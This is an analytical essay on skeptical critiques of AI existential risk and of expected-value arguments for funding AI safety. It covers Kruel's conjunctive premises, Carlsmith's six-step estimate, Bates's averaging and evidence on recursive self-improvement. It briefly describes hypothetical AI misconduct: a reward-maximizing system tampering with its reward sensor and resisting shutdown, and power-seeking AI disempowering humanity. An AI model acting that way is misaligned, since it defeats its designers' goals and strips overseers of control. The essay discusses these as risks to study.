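# Skeptical critiques of AI existential risk and of the charitable case for funding AI safety

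## The case for giving to AI safety, and what its critics deny

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent harm, especially catastrophe, from advanced artificial intelligence. Charities have raised money for it since the 2000s, and some of their supporters believe that a dollar given to AI safety does more good than one given to any other cause. Critics have disputed this since about 2010. Some think the danger is imaginary. Others take the danger seriously but doubt that donations will reduce it. Many object mainly to the calculations donors use to compare preventing possible human extinction with buying malaria nets.

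In its simplest form, the donor's argument is that advanced AI may cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. (A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if no one died.) Work done now can make such a catastrophe less likely, and donations can fund that work. So much is at stake that even a slight reduction in the risk outweighs what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

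The first charity to make this argument to donors was the Singularity Institute (SI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to hasten the arrival of AI more capable than humans. In 2005, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it turned to countering the dangers of such AI. The argument reached larger donors through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with money and careers. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, looks for the programs that save or improve the most lives per dollar, chiefly in global health. Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, grew out of GiveWell. It funds AI safety and, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, has historically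 been the largest single donor to the programs GiveWell recommends.

In 2016, when he led Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky set out the case for AI as a cause in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged the cause by its importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether effort can achieve anything). He put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He defined this as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He worried about misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, and about accidents, where the central idea is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend.

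His example comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a numerical reward. DeepMind's Atari player used the game score as its reward and became very good at many Atari games. A far more capable system, no longer confined to a video game, could alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always reads the maximum, then resist shutdown for as long as possible. This would formally solve the problem the programmers wrote down, though it is presumably not what they wanted. The behavior might not emerge until the system had become quite sophisticated.

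Karnofsky's rough impression was that the overall likelihood of such an accident was not high, given that people would take measures against it, but that it might still be high enough to matter greatly because of the stakes. The donor's argument can therefore start from a fairly small probability and multiply it by the size of the stakes.

### The formula and a worked example

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $500 has an expected value of $5. Applied to a gift to AI safety, the calculation is

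**value of the gift = P × f × V**

where P is the probability of an AI catastrophe without the gift, f is the fraction of P that the gift removes, and V is the value lost in the catastrophe.

Suppose that $1 billion spent on AI safety removes 1% of the risk, so that f = 0.01. This figure is invented. Nobody has measured f, and the 1% serves only to make the sum definite. Suppose also that V is just the lives of the 8 billion people now alive, with nothing added for later generations. P must then be the probability of extinction in particular, since a catastrophe that leaves everyone alive costs no lives on this count. The expected number of lives saved is

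P × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = P × 80,000,000

and dividing $1 billion by this number gives a cost per expected life saved of **$12.50 / P**. If P is 10%, a life costs $125. At 1% it costs $1,250, and at 0.1% it costs $12,500.

Whether these prices are good depends on what else the money could buy. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost per life saved for each of its four recommended programs, based on grants made from 2022 to 2024. Setting $12.50 / P equal to each average gives the probability P at which the imaginary AI gift would match that program's cost per life saved.

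| Program | Cost per life saved | Break-even P |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 0.36% |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 | 0.31% |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $4,500 | 0.28% |
| Nets to prevent malaria | $5,500 | 0.23% |

More recent grants fall in the same range. The largest in GiveWell's *All Categories Blogs* is $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert about 67,000 deaths, or roughly $4,100 per death averted. Effective altruists often use a round figure of $5,000, as does Astral Codex Ten's *The One Comment All The Real Effective Altruists Had About "The Altruists"* (2026). At that figure, the break-even P is 0.25%.

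So an estimate of the risk can determine where money should go even if only people now alive count. Two donors who agree about everything except P, which one puts at 1% and the other at 0.1%, should send their money to different places. Some advocates also count the trillions of people who might live later, which gives far larger values for V.

The break-even point depends as much on f as on P. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion breaks even only if P × f is at least 1 in 40,000. If f is 1%, P must be at least 0.25%, but if f is 0.01%, P must be at least 25%, which very few critics and not all advocates would accept.

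The break-even P also depends on the alternative use of the money. Coefficient Giving has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 through 2028, and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledges that more funding lowers the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's marginal grants. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered the standard for its own global health grants from about $50 to about $100 per year of healthy life. If the cost of saving the next life rose to $10,000, the break-even P would drop to 0.125%. AI safety funding presumably has diminishing returns as well, which the example ignores by treating every dollar of the billion as equally useful.

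GiveWell's side of the comparison is also uncertain. GiveWell (2017) says it does not take its cost-effectiveness estimates literally because they rest on limited data, guesses about whether a result will carry over from one place to another, and value judgments with which donors may disagree. It also weighs the strength of the evidence and an organization's track record. Still, its estimate for nets draws on many studies, while the 1% figure has no comparable evidence to support it.

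A price of $125 a life should arouse some suspicion in any case. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody could save a life for a dollar, because donors who spend tens of billions on effective charity would already have used up every such opportunity, and the same reasoning applies at $125. Advocates can answer that such opportunities remain in AI safety because the field is neglected and few people look for them. In 2016 Karnofsky could point to only a few organizations working to reduce the risk, most of them connected to effective altruism, but this answer weakens as the field's budget grows.

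### What the critics deny

The formula is a convenient way to sort the critics, who differ a good deal in what they reject.

Many critics dispute P, the probability that AI causes extinction. In 2012, for example, Alexander Kruel presented the danger as the product of many uncertain steps. Other writers doubt that AI will far outstrip human power or that it will have harmful goals. Someone who puts P at only 1% may feel thoroughly skeptical, but in the worked example the gift would still save a life for $1,250, a quarter of the usual price. To defeat the case for the gift by disputing P alone, a critic has to argue that P is below 1 in 400.

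Other critics object that no one can justify any estimate of P, which they can argue without thinking the danger is small. If P has no defensible value, neither does $12.50 / P, and the gift can't be compared with nets. Karnofsky's own estimate illustrates the difficulty. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10%" with moderate robustness, but only "at least 1%" with high robustness. These lower bounds differ by a factor of ten, even though the arrival of the technology is easier to estimate than the chance that it kills everyone. In the example, a tenfold change in P is enough to turn a gift that easily beats GiveWell's programs into one that loses to them.

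Objections to V mostly concern future generations, and a donor who counts only people now alive can ignore them. But even the example's modest V is open to some dispute. GiveWell's programs mainly save children under five, who may have 60 years ahead of them, whereas a random living person may have 40. On these rough figures, counting years of life instead of lives raises the break-even P from 0.25% to about 0.38%, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty in P or f.

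Some critics accept all the numbers but object to multiplying them together. Take a donor with $5,000 who believes that P is 10%. Under the example's assumptions, the gift has five chances in a billion of preventing extinction. Multiplying by 8 billion people gives 40 expected lives saved, compared with one from giving through GiveWell. But the gift will almost certainly change nothing. Defenders can reply that malaria nets are a gamble too. GiveWell credits the Congo grant with 46 million nets that nobody would otherwise have distributed, or about 690 nets for each death averted, so a donor who buys one net will most likely save no one. That is true, but the gambles average out over 46 million nets, and the donors can be fairly confident that together they will save many children. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so the risk doesn't average out however many people donate to AI safety.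 The dispute over whether this difference should matter to a donor is about expected value itself, so better forecasts would not resolve it.

Of the numbers in the example, f has the least evidence behind it. Campos and Schiff observe that some of the movement's concerns may bear out only in the future, which limits useful feedback on what works. GiveWell can check whether a finished program had the projected effect. In 2011 it examined someone else's published cost-effectiveness figure in global health and found it wrong by a factor of about 100. An error of that size in f, in the unfavorable direction, would raise the break-even P from 0.25% to 25%.

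Small donors have a further reason to doubt f. If a large foundation would have paid for the work anyway, a private gift only frees the foundation's money for something else. tlevin (2024), who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity, disputes this in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*. The post lists work that large funders cannot or will not cover: projects that need money quickly, political campaigns with legal limits on each donor's contribution, areas the foundations have decided not to fund, and organizations that would be healthier with more than one backer. This is a good answer to the claim that a small gift adds nothing, but it does not provide a figure for f, because work that would otherwise go unfunded may not lower the risk of extinction.

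Finally, critics question the assumption that a gift can at worst be wasted. Karnofsky conceded in 2016 that it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good. He believed that efforts to publicize the danger had already contributed to inaccurate media portrayals, which could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. In the formula, harm is a negative f, and even a moderate chance of it can greatly raise the break-even P. If the $1 billion has a 60% chance of removing 1% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 1%, the expected f is 0.2%, and the break-even P rises fivefold, to 1.25%. Critics who worry less about the risk itself may also object that the same money would have saved children's lives.

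A person can therefore accept that AI might cause extinction and still have reason not to fund AI safety. Someone who puts the probability of extinction by AI at 10%, but thinks $1 billion would remove only a thousandth of one percent of that risk, would pay $125,000 per life saved and should buy bed nets instead. Karnofsky took a broadly similar position in 2012, when he thought the cause might well be important but advised against giving to SI. Conversely, a donor who puts P at 0.5%, and so thinks humanity almost certain to survive AI, would pay $2,500 per life saved if the invented f is right, and on expected value alone should give to AI safety.

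## Whether the risk depends on many uncertain steps

One way to argue that P is small is to list everything that would have to happen before AI could end humanity, and then ask how likely it is that all of it will. Alexander Kruel did this in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), which he posted under the name XiXiDu on LessWrong, a forum where many of SI's supporters wrote. SI expected the danger to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. The extreme form of this is an "intelligence explosion". Kruel named five premises that must all be true for an intelligence explosion to happen, and four more that must be true for SI to be a worthwhile charity:

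- **P1.** Fast, dangerous recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
- **P2.** It is physically possible.
- **P3.** It is economically feasible.
- **P4.** It is the default result of creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad mental abilities of a human.
- **P5.** People develop AGI quickly.
- **P6.** SI can solve "friendly AI", the problem of building an AI that is safe for humanity.
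- **P7.** SI does not increase the risk from AI.
- **P8.** SI does not cause something worse, such as a botched friendly AI that makes life a misery for everyone.
- **P9.** It makes sense to support SI now.

Kruel wrote the probability of an intelligence explosion as the probability that P1 to P5 are all true. He treated the case for the charity the same way, using P6 to P9 and assuming the first five were true. He concluded that the case for the risk is "strongly conjunctive", meaning that several things must all be true for it to hold. A disjunctive case would need only one of several things to be true.

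He gave no probabilities for the premises. If each of the first five has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33%. At 50% each the chance is 3%, and at 95% each it is 77%. So the five steps are compatible with an explosion being very unlikely or quite likely, depending on these probabilities.

Even at 3%, the donation in the worked example would be worthwhile, because the donor breaks even when P is 0.25%. If an explosion meant extinction, the product would fall to 0.25% if each of the five steps had a probability of about 30%. The other four premises, P6 to P9, could lower it further, but they mostly concern f, which the example already sets at only 1%, so multiplying by them as well would probably count some of the same doubts twice.

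### When multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Readers can easily get this wrong with Kruel's first three premises. Anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, so P3 implies P1 and P2. If P3 has a 50% chance of being true, so do all three together, but someone who gives each premise 50% separately and multiplies will get 12.5%. Kruel's formula avoids this error because it refers to the joint truth of the premises, though his layout makes the mistake easy to make.

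Yudkowsky calls the general pattern the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example, in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver named six stages that Trump had to pass, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Silver may have been right that the nomination was unlikely at the start, but Yudkowsky argues that he mistakenly judged the later stages as if Trump were still the weak candidate Silver had imagined in August. A Trump who had passed the first four stages would be a strong candidate.

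A similar mistake is possible with AI. Someone who thinks AI progress is generally slow and hard may therefore doubt both that AGI will arrive soon and that it could overpower humanity. If AGI does arrive soon, they were wrong about progress and should also have less doubt that it could overpower humanity. This adjustment is difficult to make before the surprise has happened.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people avoid giving extreme probabilities. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who says 80% every time will get 26%. A skeptic can lower the result further by splitting the steps into smaller ones. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

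That seems too strong, since the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem and some events do have many preconditions. Jeff Kaufman defended multiplying the probabilities of successive steps in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had singled out his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones, and that he had wanted cryonics to work, so he was hardly a motivated skeptic. He granted that it is very hard to judge a fourth step as though three surprising ones had already happened. But he pointed out that businesses use the same method to predict how many people will complete the steps to a purchase, and in his view it works much better than guessing the final rate directly.

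Kaufman's example illustrates multiplication well in general, but a business can count how many customers drop out at each step. Nobody has a record of past AGI projects from which to estimate P4.

### Other routes to catastrophe

Kruel's first five premises give the probability of an intelligence explosion, which equals P only if AI has no other way of ending humanity. Luke Muehlhauser, then SI's executive director, disputed that assumption in a 2012 reply to Karnofsky, who had also called SI's scenario conjunctive. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks because they are easier to copy and modify than people, that they won't necessarily do things people like, that research can improve the odds, and that few people are doing that research. This argument doesn't require a "fast takeoff", a very rapid rise from modest to overwhelming AI capability. He added that rapid change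 could happen without self-improvement. If plenty of computers are already available when someone works out the software, one AI could become 10 billion as fast as the software can be copied.

This is a fair answer to P1, P2, P3 and P5, which Kruel needed only for a fast explosion. But Muehlhauser's argument also depends on four claims all being true. These claims are broader than Kruel's, so they are more probable but establish less. Machines could do many things people dislike without killing everyone. Karnofsky accepted that some of his criticisms were weaker if SI's mission was broad, but he thought a charity with a broad mission had to be more impressive to deserve support.

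Researchers at MIRI, SI's successor, have made the same kind of argument about a single step. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AGI could quickly outperform humans through an advantage in either speed or mathematical ability alone.

Considering only one route to catastrophe can understate the risk. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, but an analyst who examined just one would report 10%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes can also overstate the risk. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give a total of 18%, but someone who finds it hard to go below 10% for anything that sounds plausible will put the total at 65%. An advocate can also keep raising the total by thinking of more routes.

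Nate Soares of MIRI went further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), arguing that survival requires several things to go right and that a failure in any of them is enough for ruin. He thinks someone must find a way to deploy AGI that prevents others from destroying the world with it, researchers must solve the technical problem of preventing misalignment, and the organizations in charge must be run well enough to manage the deployment safely. He puts the chance that AGI leads to ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

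Soares's argument has the same form as Kruel's with the outcomes exchanged, so it is open to the same objections. Three steps at 46% each would put survival at about 10%, and 46% is the kind of middling number that Yudkowsky warns about. Soares may also leave out some routes to survival, such as AGI turning out to be much less powerful than he expects. The two mainly disagree about the default outcome, since Kruel assumes that humanity survives unless a series of unusual things occurs, while Soares assumes that it perishes unless people succeed at several difficult tasks. Determining which default is correct requires arguments about how powerful AI will be and what it will try to do, rather than a count of steps.

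A disjunctive risk also doesn't necessarily make a gift more valuable. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several ways AI could go badly because a remedy for one may worsen another. Governments could restrict access to the most advanced models to prevent misuse, but this could help a small group concentrate power. In the example with three routes at 10% each, a program that eliminated one route would cut the total from 27% to 19%. If it also doubled the chance of another, the total would be 28%, slightly above the original 27%.

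### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy. Unlike Kruel, Carlsmith was worried about the risk. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He called these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) and estimated how likely each of six claims was to be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

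| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
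| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to make an AI system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But he thought it might be enough to select strongly against visible power-seeking in training, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. On the fifth step, he saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the disempowerment of all humanity. A disaster on the smaller scale might frighten governments into acting.

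None of Carlsmith's six steps requires a fast takeoff or recursive self-improvement. He pointed out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single human rules the world, and that many competing AI systems might leave humans in a similar position. If he is right, the argument for AI risk doesn't need Kruel's P5.

He also took some precautions against the errors that Yudkowsky describes. His probabilities are conditional, and he called the product a lower bound because AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. To test whether the number of steps had influenced the result, he reduced the argument to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, as he admitted, because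 he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six. No set of steps is uniquely correct. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument with somewhat different claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

Carlsmith had limited confidence in the 5% estimate. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the steps. Modest changes to several steps can produce a revision of that size. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15%, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, doubles the product. A reader who now considers the first step certain but keeps Carlsmith's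 other original figures gets 7.9%.

Other people went through the same six steps and reached very different answers. Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review the report. Soares was one of them, and his 90% is many times Carlsmith's first estimate, though it covers a lifetime rather than the years to 2070. The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the framing biases estimates downward. He would rather ask whether humanity reaches a state in which a catastrophe has become extremely unlikely than whether it avoids one, as Carlsmith does. Under Lifland's standard, a world that gets to 2070 without disaster would not count as a success if dangerous AI systems were still in use, although it would under Carlsmith's.

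Carlsmith's argument needs a seventh step to fit the worked example, because the example counts only deaths, and people might survive the catastrophe he describes, in which humanity permanently loses power. If one in 20 such catastrophes killed everyone, his original 5.1% would give a P of about 0.25%, the break-even point. A skeptic could therefore accept all of Carlsmith's figures and the invented f and still prefer malaria nets, but only by believing that AI systems that had taken power from humanity would leave some people alive at least 95% of the time.

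### The typical risk and the average risk

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, offered a more technical reason to lower the estimates. He wrote it for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. Bates asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk for their probabilities on six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents AGI. The averages ranged from 57% for AI permanently disempowering humanity to 97% for strong incentives to build it, and their product was 18.7%.

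Bates thought this figure misleading because the respondents disagreed so widely, so he borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilizations. In each of 5,000 runs, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the resulting risks were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure, a kind of average called the geometric mean, was 1.6%.

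The low results are so common because a low answer at one step lowers the product more than a high answer at another can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. If one of them is 10% instead, the product is below 1%, and raising one of the others to 100% would not bring it back to 5%. People can pick a very low number at any of the six steps, so the typical product is well below the average one.

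The size of the gap depends on the respondents. When Bates removed the most extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, the 1.6% rose to about 7%. The method also combines different people's answers as if the answer to one step were unrelated to the answers to the others. If people who give one step a high probability tend to give the other steps high probabilities too, the method produces too few high products.

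But the larger question for a donor is which average to use. Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the root and converts the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of his 5,000 risks was 9.65%, six times as high. The 18.7% is higher still because the averages used to calculate it were also geometric means of odds, which gave less weight to low answers when most answers were high. If the steps are independent, the ordinary mean of the products equals the product of the ordinary means, however widely the answers vary. Uncertainty about the steps therefore does not by itself reduce the mean, although it makes low risks typical.

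Someone who maximizes expected value needs the ordinary mean. Suppose a coin flip has set the risk of extinction at either 0.1% or 19.9%, and nobody has seen the result. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.6%, the same as Bates's headline, while the ordinary mean is 10%. With f at 1%, a gift of $1 billion saves 80,000 expected lives if the risk is low and 15.9 million if it is high. The average is 8 million, or $125 per life, the same as if P were known to be 10%. A donor who used 1.6% would expect to save only about 1.3 million. If the risk is low, the gift is a worse buy than nets, but the lives it saves if the risk is high more than make up for that.

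Bates preferred to look at the whole distribution and didn't consider either average very important. He also didn't regard a risk of 1.6% as negligible. He expected most work that was cost-effective before his essay to remain so, and in the worked example a P of 1.6% still gives a price of about $780 per life. He mainly recommended spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. In the coin example, the donor would switch to nets, at $5,000 a life, on learning that the risk was 0.1%. Knowing the risk is worth up to about $7 million of the $1 billion, which is useful but modest, because most of the expected benefit comes from the case where the donor would give to AI safety anyway.

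Using the mean of P is right only if the gift removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases. But the risk may be high because misalignment is very hard to prevent, in which case money would probably achieve less. Suppose f is 1% when the risk is 0.1%, but only 0.01% when the risk is 19.9%. The expected number of lives saved then falls from 8 million to about 120,000, and the cost per life saved rises to roughly $8,400, which is higher than for GiveWell's programs.

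## Objections to the claim that AI will far outstrip human power

An AI system could take power from humanity, or kill everyone, only if it could overcome people trying to stop it. Advocates of AI safety often argue that this could happen by making three claims: that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate, that greater intelligence brings much greater power, and that all this will happen too fast for people to notice and correct their mistakes. A critic does not have to reject all three. An AI might become brilliant at mathematics within a month and still control no factories or soldiers. One that took fifty years to become powerful would give people many chances to change course.

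### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in the mid-1960s. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

The explosion doesn't follow from that alone, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied a further premise in 2010. With his addition, the argument goes roughly like this:

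1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing intelligent machines.
2. That machine will design a successor more intelligent than itself.
3. Any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.
4. Each generation will therefore improve on the last by at least as large a percentage as the one before.
5. If the generations follow one another quickly, machines will soon be far more intelligent than people.

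Chalmers called premise 3 the "proportionality thesis", and the argument depends almost entirely on it. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, on some agreed measure. If every generation also gains 10%, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. If each gain is only nine-tenths the size of the previous one (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), no successor ever reaches three times the first machine's intelligence.

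The philosopher David Thorstad finds the support for premise 3 very thin. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) points out that Chalmers relied on one example: a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person let Turing design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. This happened at the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Thorstad also thinks that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines, in which case the example isn't about intelligence.

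Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, gave a more detailed model in 2014. He set the growth rate of intelligence equal to the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. Once AI does most of the work, effort grows in proportion to intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Bostrom assumed the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, which makes the growth rate proportional to the square of intelligence. In his illustration, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and it becomes infinite at 18 months.

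To argue that improvement gets easier, Bostrom supposed that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because chipmakers added enough labor and money to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity, which suggests that improvement gets harder.

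### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that no one restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but to fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

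This is good evidence against a thesis that is supposed to hold for every generation of machines, but it doesn't show that AI progress must slow down. Moore's law held for decades because research effort kept growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models AI in the same way but adds a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. New ideas become harder to find while research effort grows, and the outcome depends on which happens faster.

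Bottlenecks could weaken the loop. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt forecasts of explosive progress, apply this rule to AI research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). If AI did half the work a hundred times as fast and left the other half unchanged, research would go only about twice as fast. The part AI can't speed up might be running experiments that need scarce computing power, or collecting data in the real world. Thorstad adds that new chip factories take time to build, and that the best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

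These arguments count strongly against Bostrom's infinite growth, but less strongly against the claim that AI is dangerous. A tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of AI research into a year. Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, or, in Chalmers's phrase, as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nobody knows whether a machine would need to be that intelligent to overpower humanity. Physical limits also haven't yet stopped the growth of computing power, since companies can buy more chips when individual chips improve slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

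Thorstad's last objection is that AI performance has grown at best linearly on almost any metric, even though computing power has grown exponentially. His examples are chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. He invited advocates to name a plausible performance metric that has grown exponentially.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task would take a skilled person when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with a sixtyfold increase. By May 2026, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable.

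So the sweeping form of Thorstad's claim has failed, but performance may still grow more slowly than computing power. From 2019 to 2025, METR's horizon doubled about every seven months, growing a little over threefold a year, while the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. Since 2024, the horizon has doubled every three to four months, growing at least eightfold a year. That is probably faster than training compute has grown, although data on recent models are scarce.

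The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, also fits Thorstad's pattern well. Each doubling of training compute adds roughly 4.5 points, however much compute developers already use. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the units. An intelligence explosion, however, depends on how much a gain in capability speeds up the search for the next one.

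### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress has reached a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. This is a weaker condition than an explosion to infinity, and it may hold only for a while.

Cunningham and colleagues base their calculation on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so that 1% more effort eventually produces 1% more efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch index. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, that gain must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. From the speedups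 that engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents has been about 9% per point.

At 9%, a discovery that improves efficiency by 10% eventually leads to a further gain of about 6%, then 3.4%, and so on, for a total of roughly 24%. AI would more than double the effect of the original discovery, but the further gains would die out unless the figure were 15% or higher.

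The gap between 9% and 15% is not large for so rough a calculation. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold rises. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left out this use of compute because they think it is still a small part of research spending. They also say that the 9% has been increasing and that a self-sustaining acceleration remains possible soon.

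Self-reported figures also suggest that AI is speeding up technical work. Technical workers surveyed by METR said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic has reported a self-assessed gain of about fourfold. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make that rating, and more code does not mean proportionately more discoveries. Even so, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reluctantly concludes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI research is on its way to being automated from end to end.

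Evidence from outside the companies is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on the experiment, the agents proposed impressive ideas, but dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data and gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own reviewing tools criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of the API budget unspent.

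Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their known position could have influenced the study. Still, agents seem to do better than this when they have a number to improve. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's head, left an automated research program running overnight on one of his company's models. It ran 37 experiments and, by his account, improved performance by 19%.

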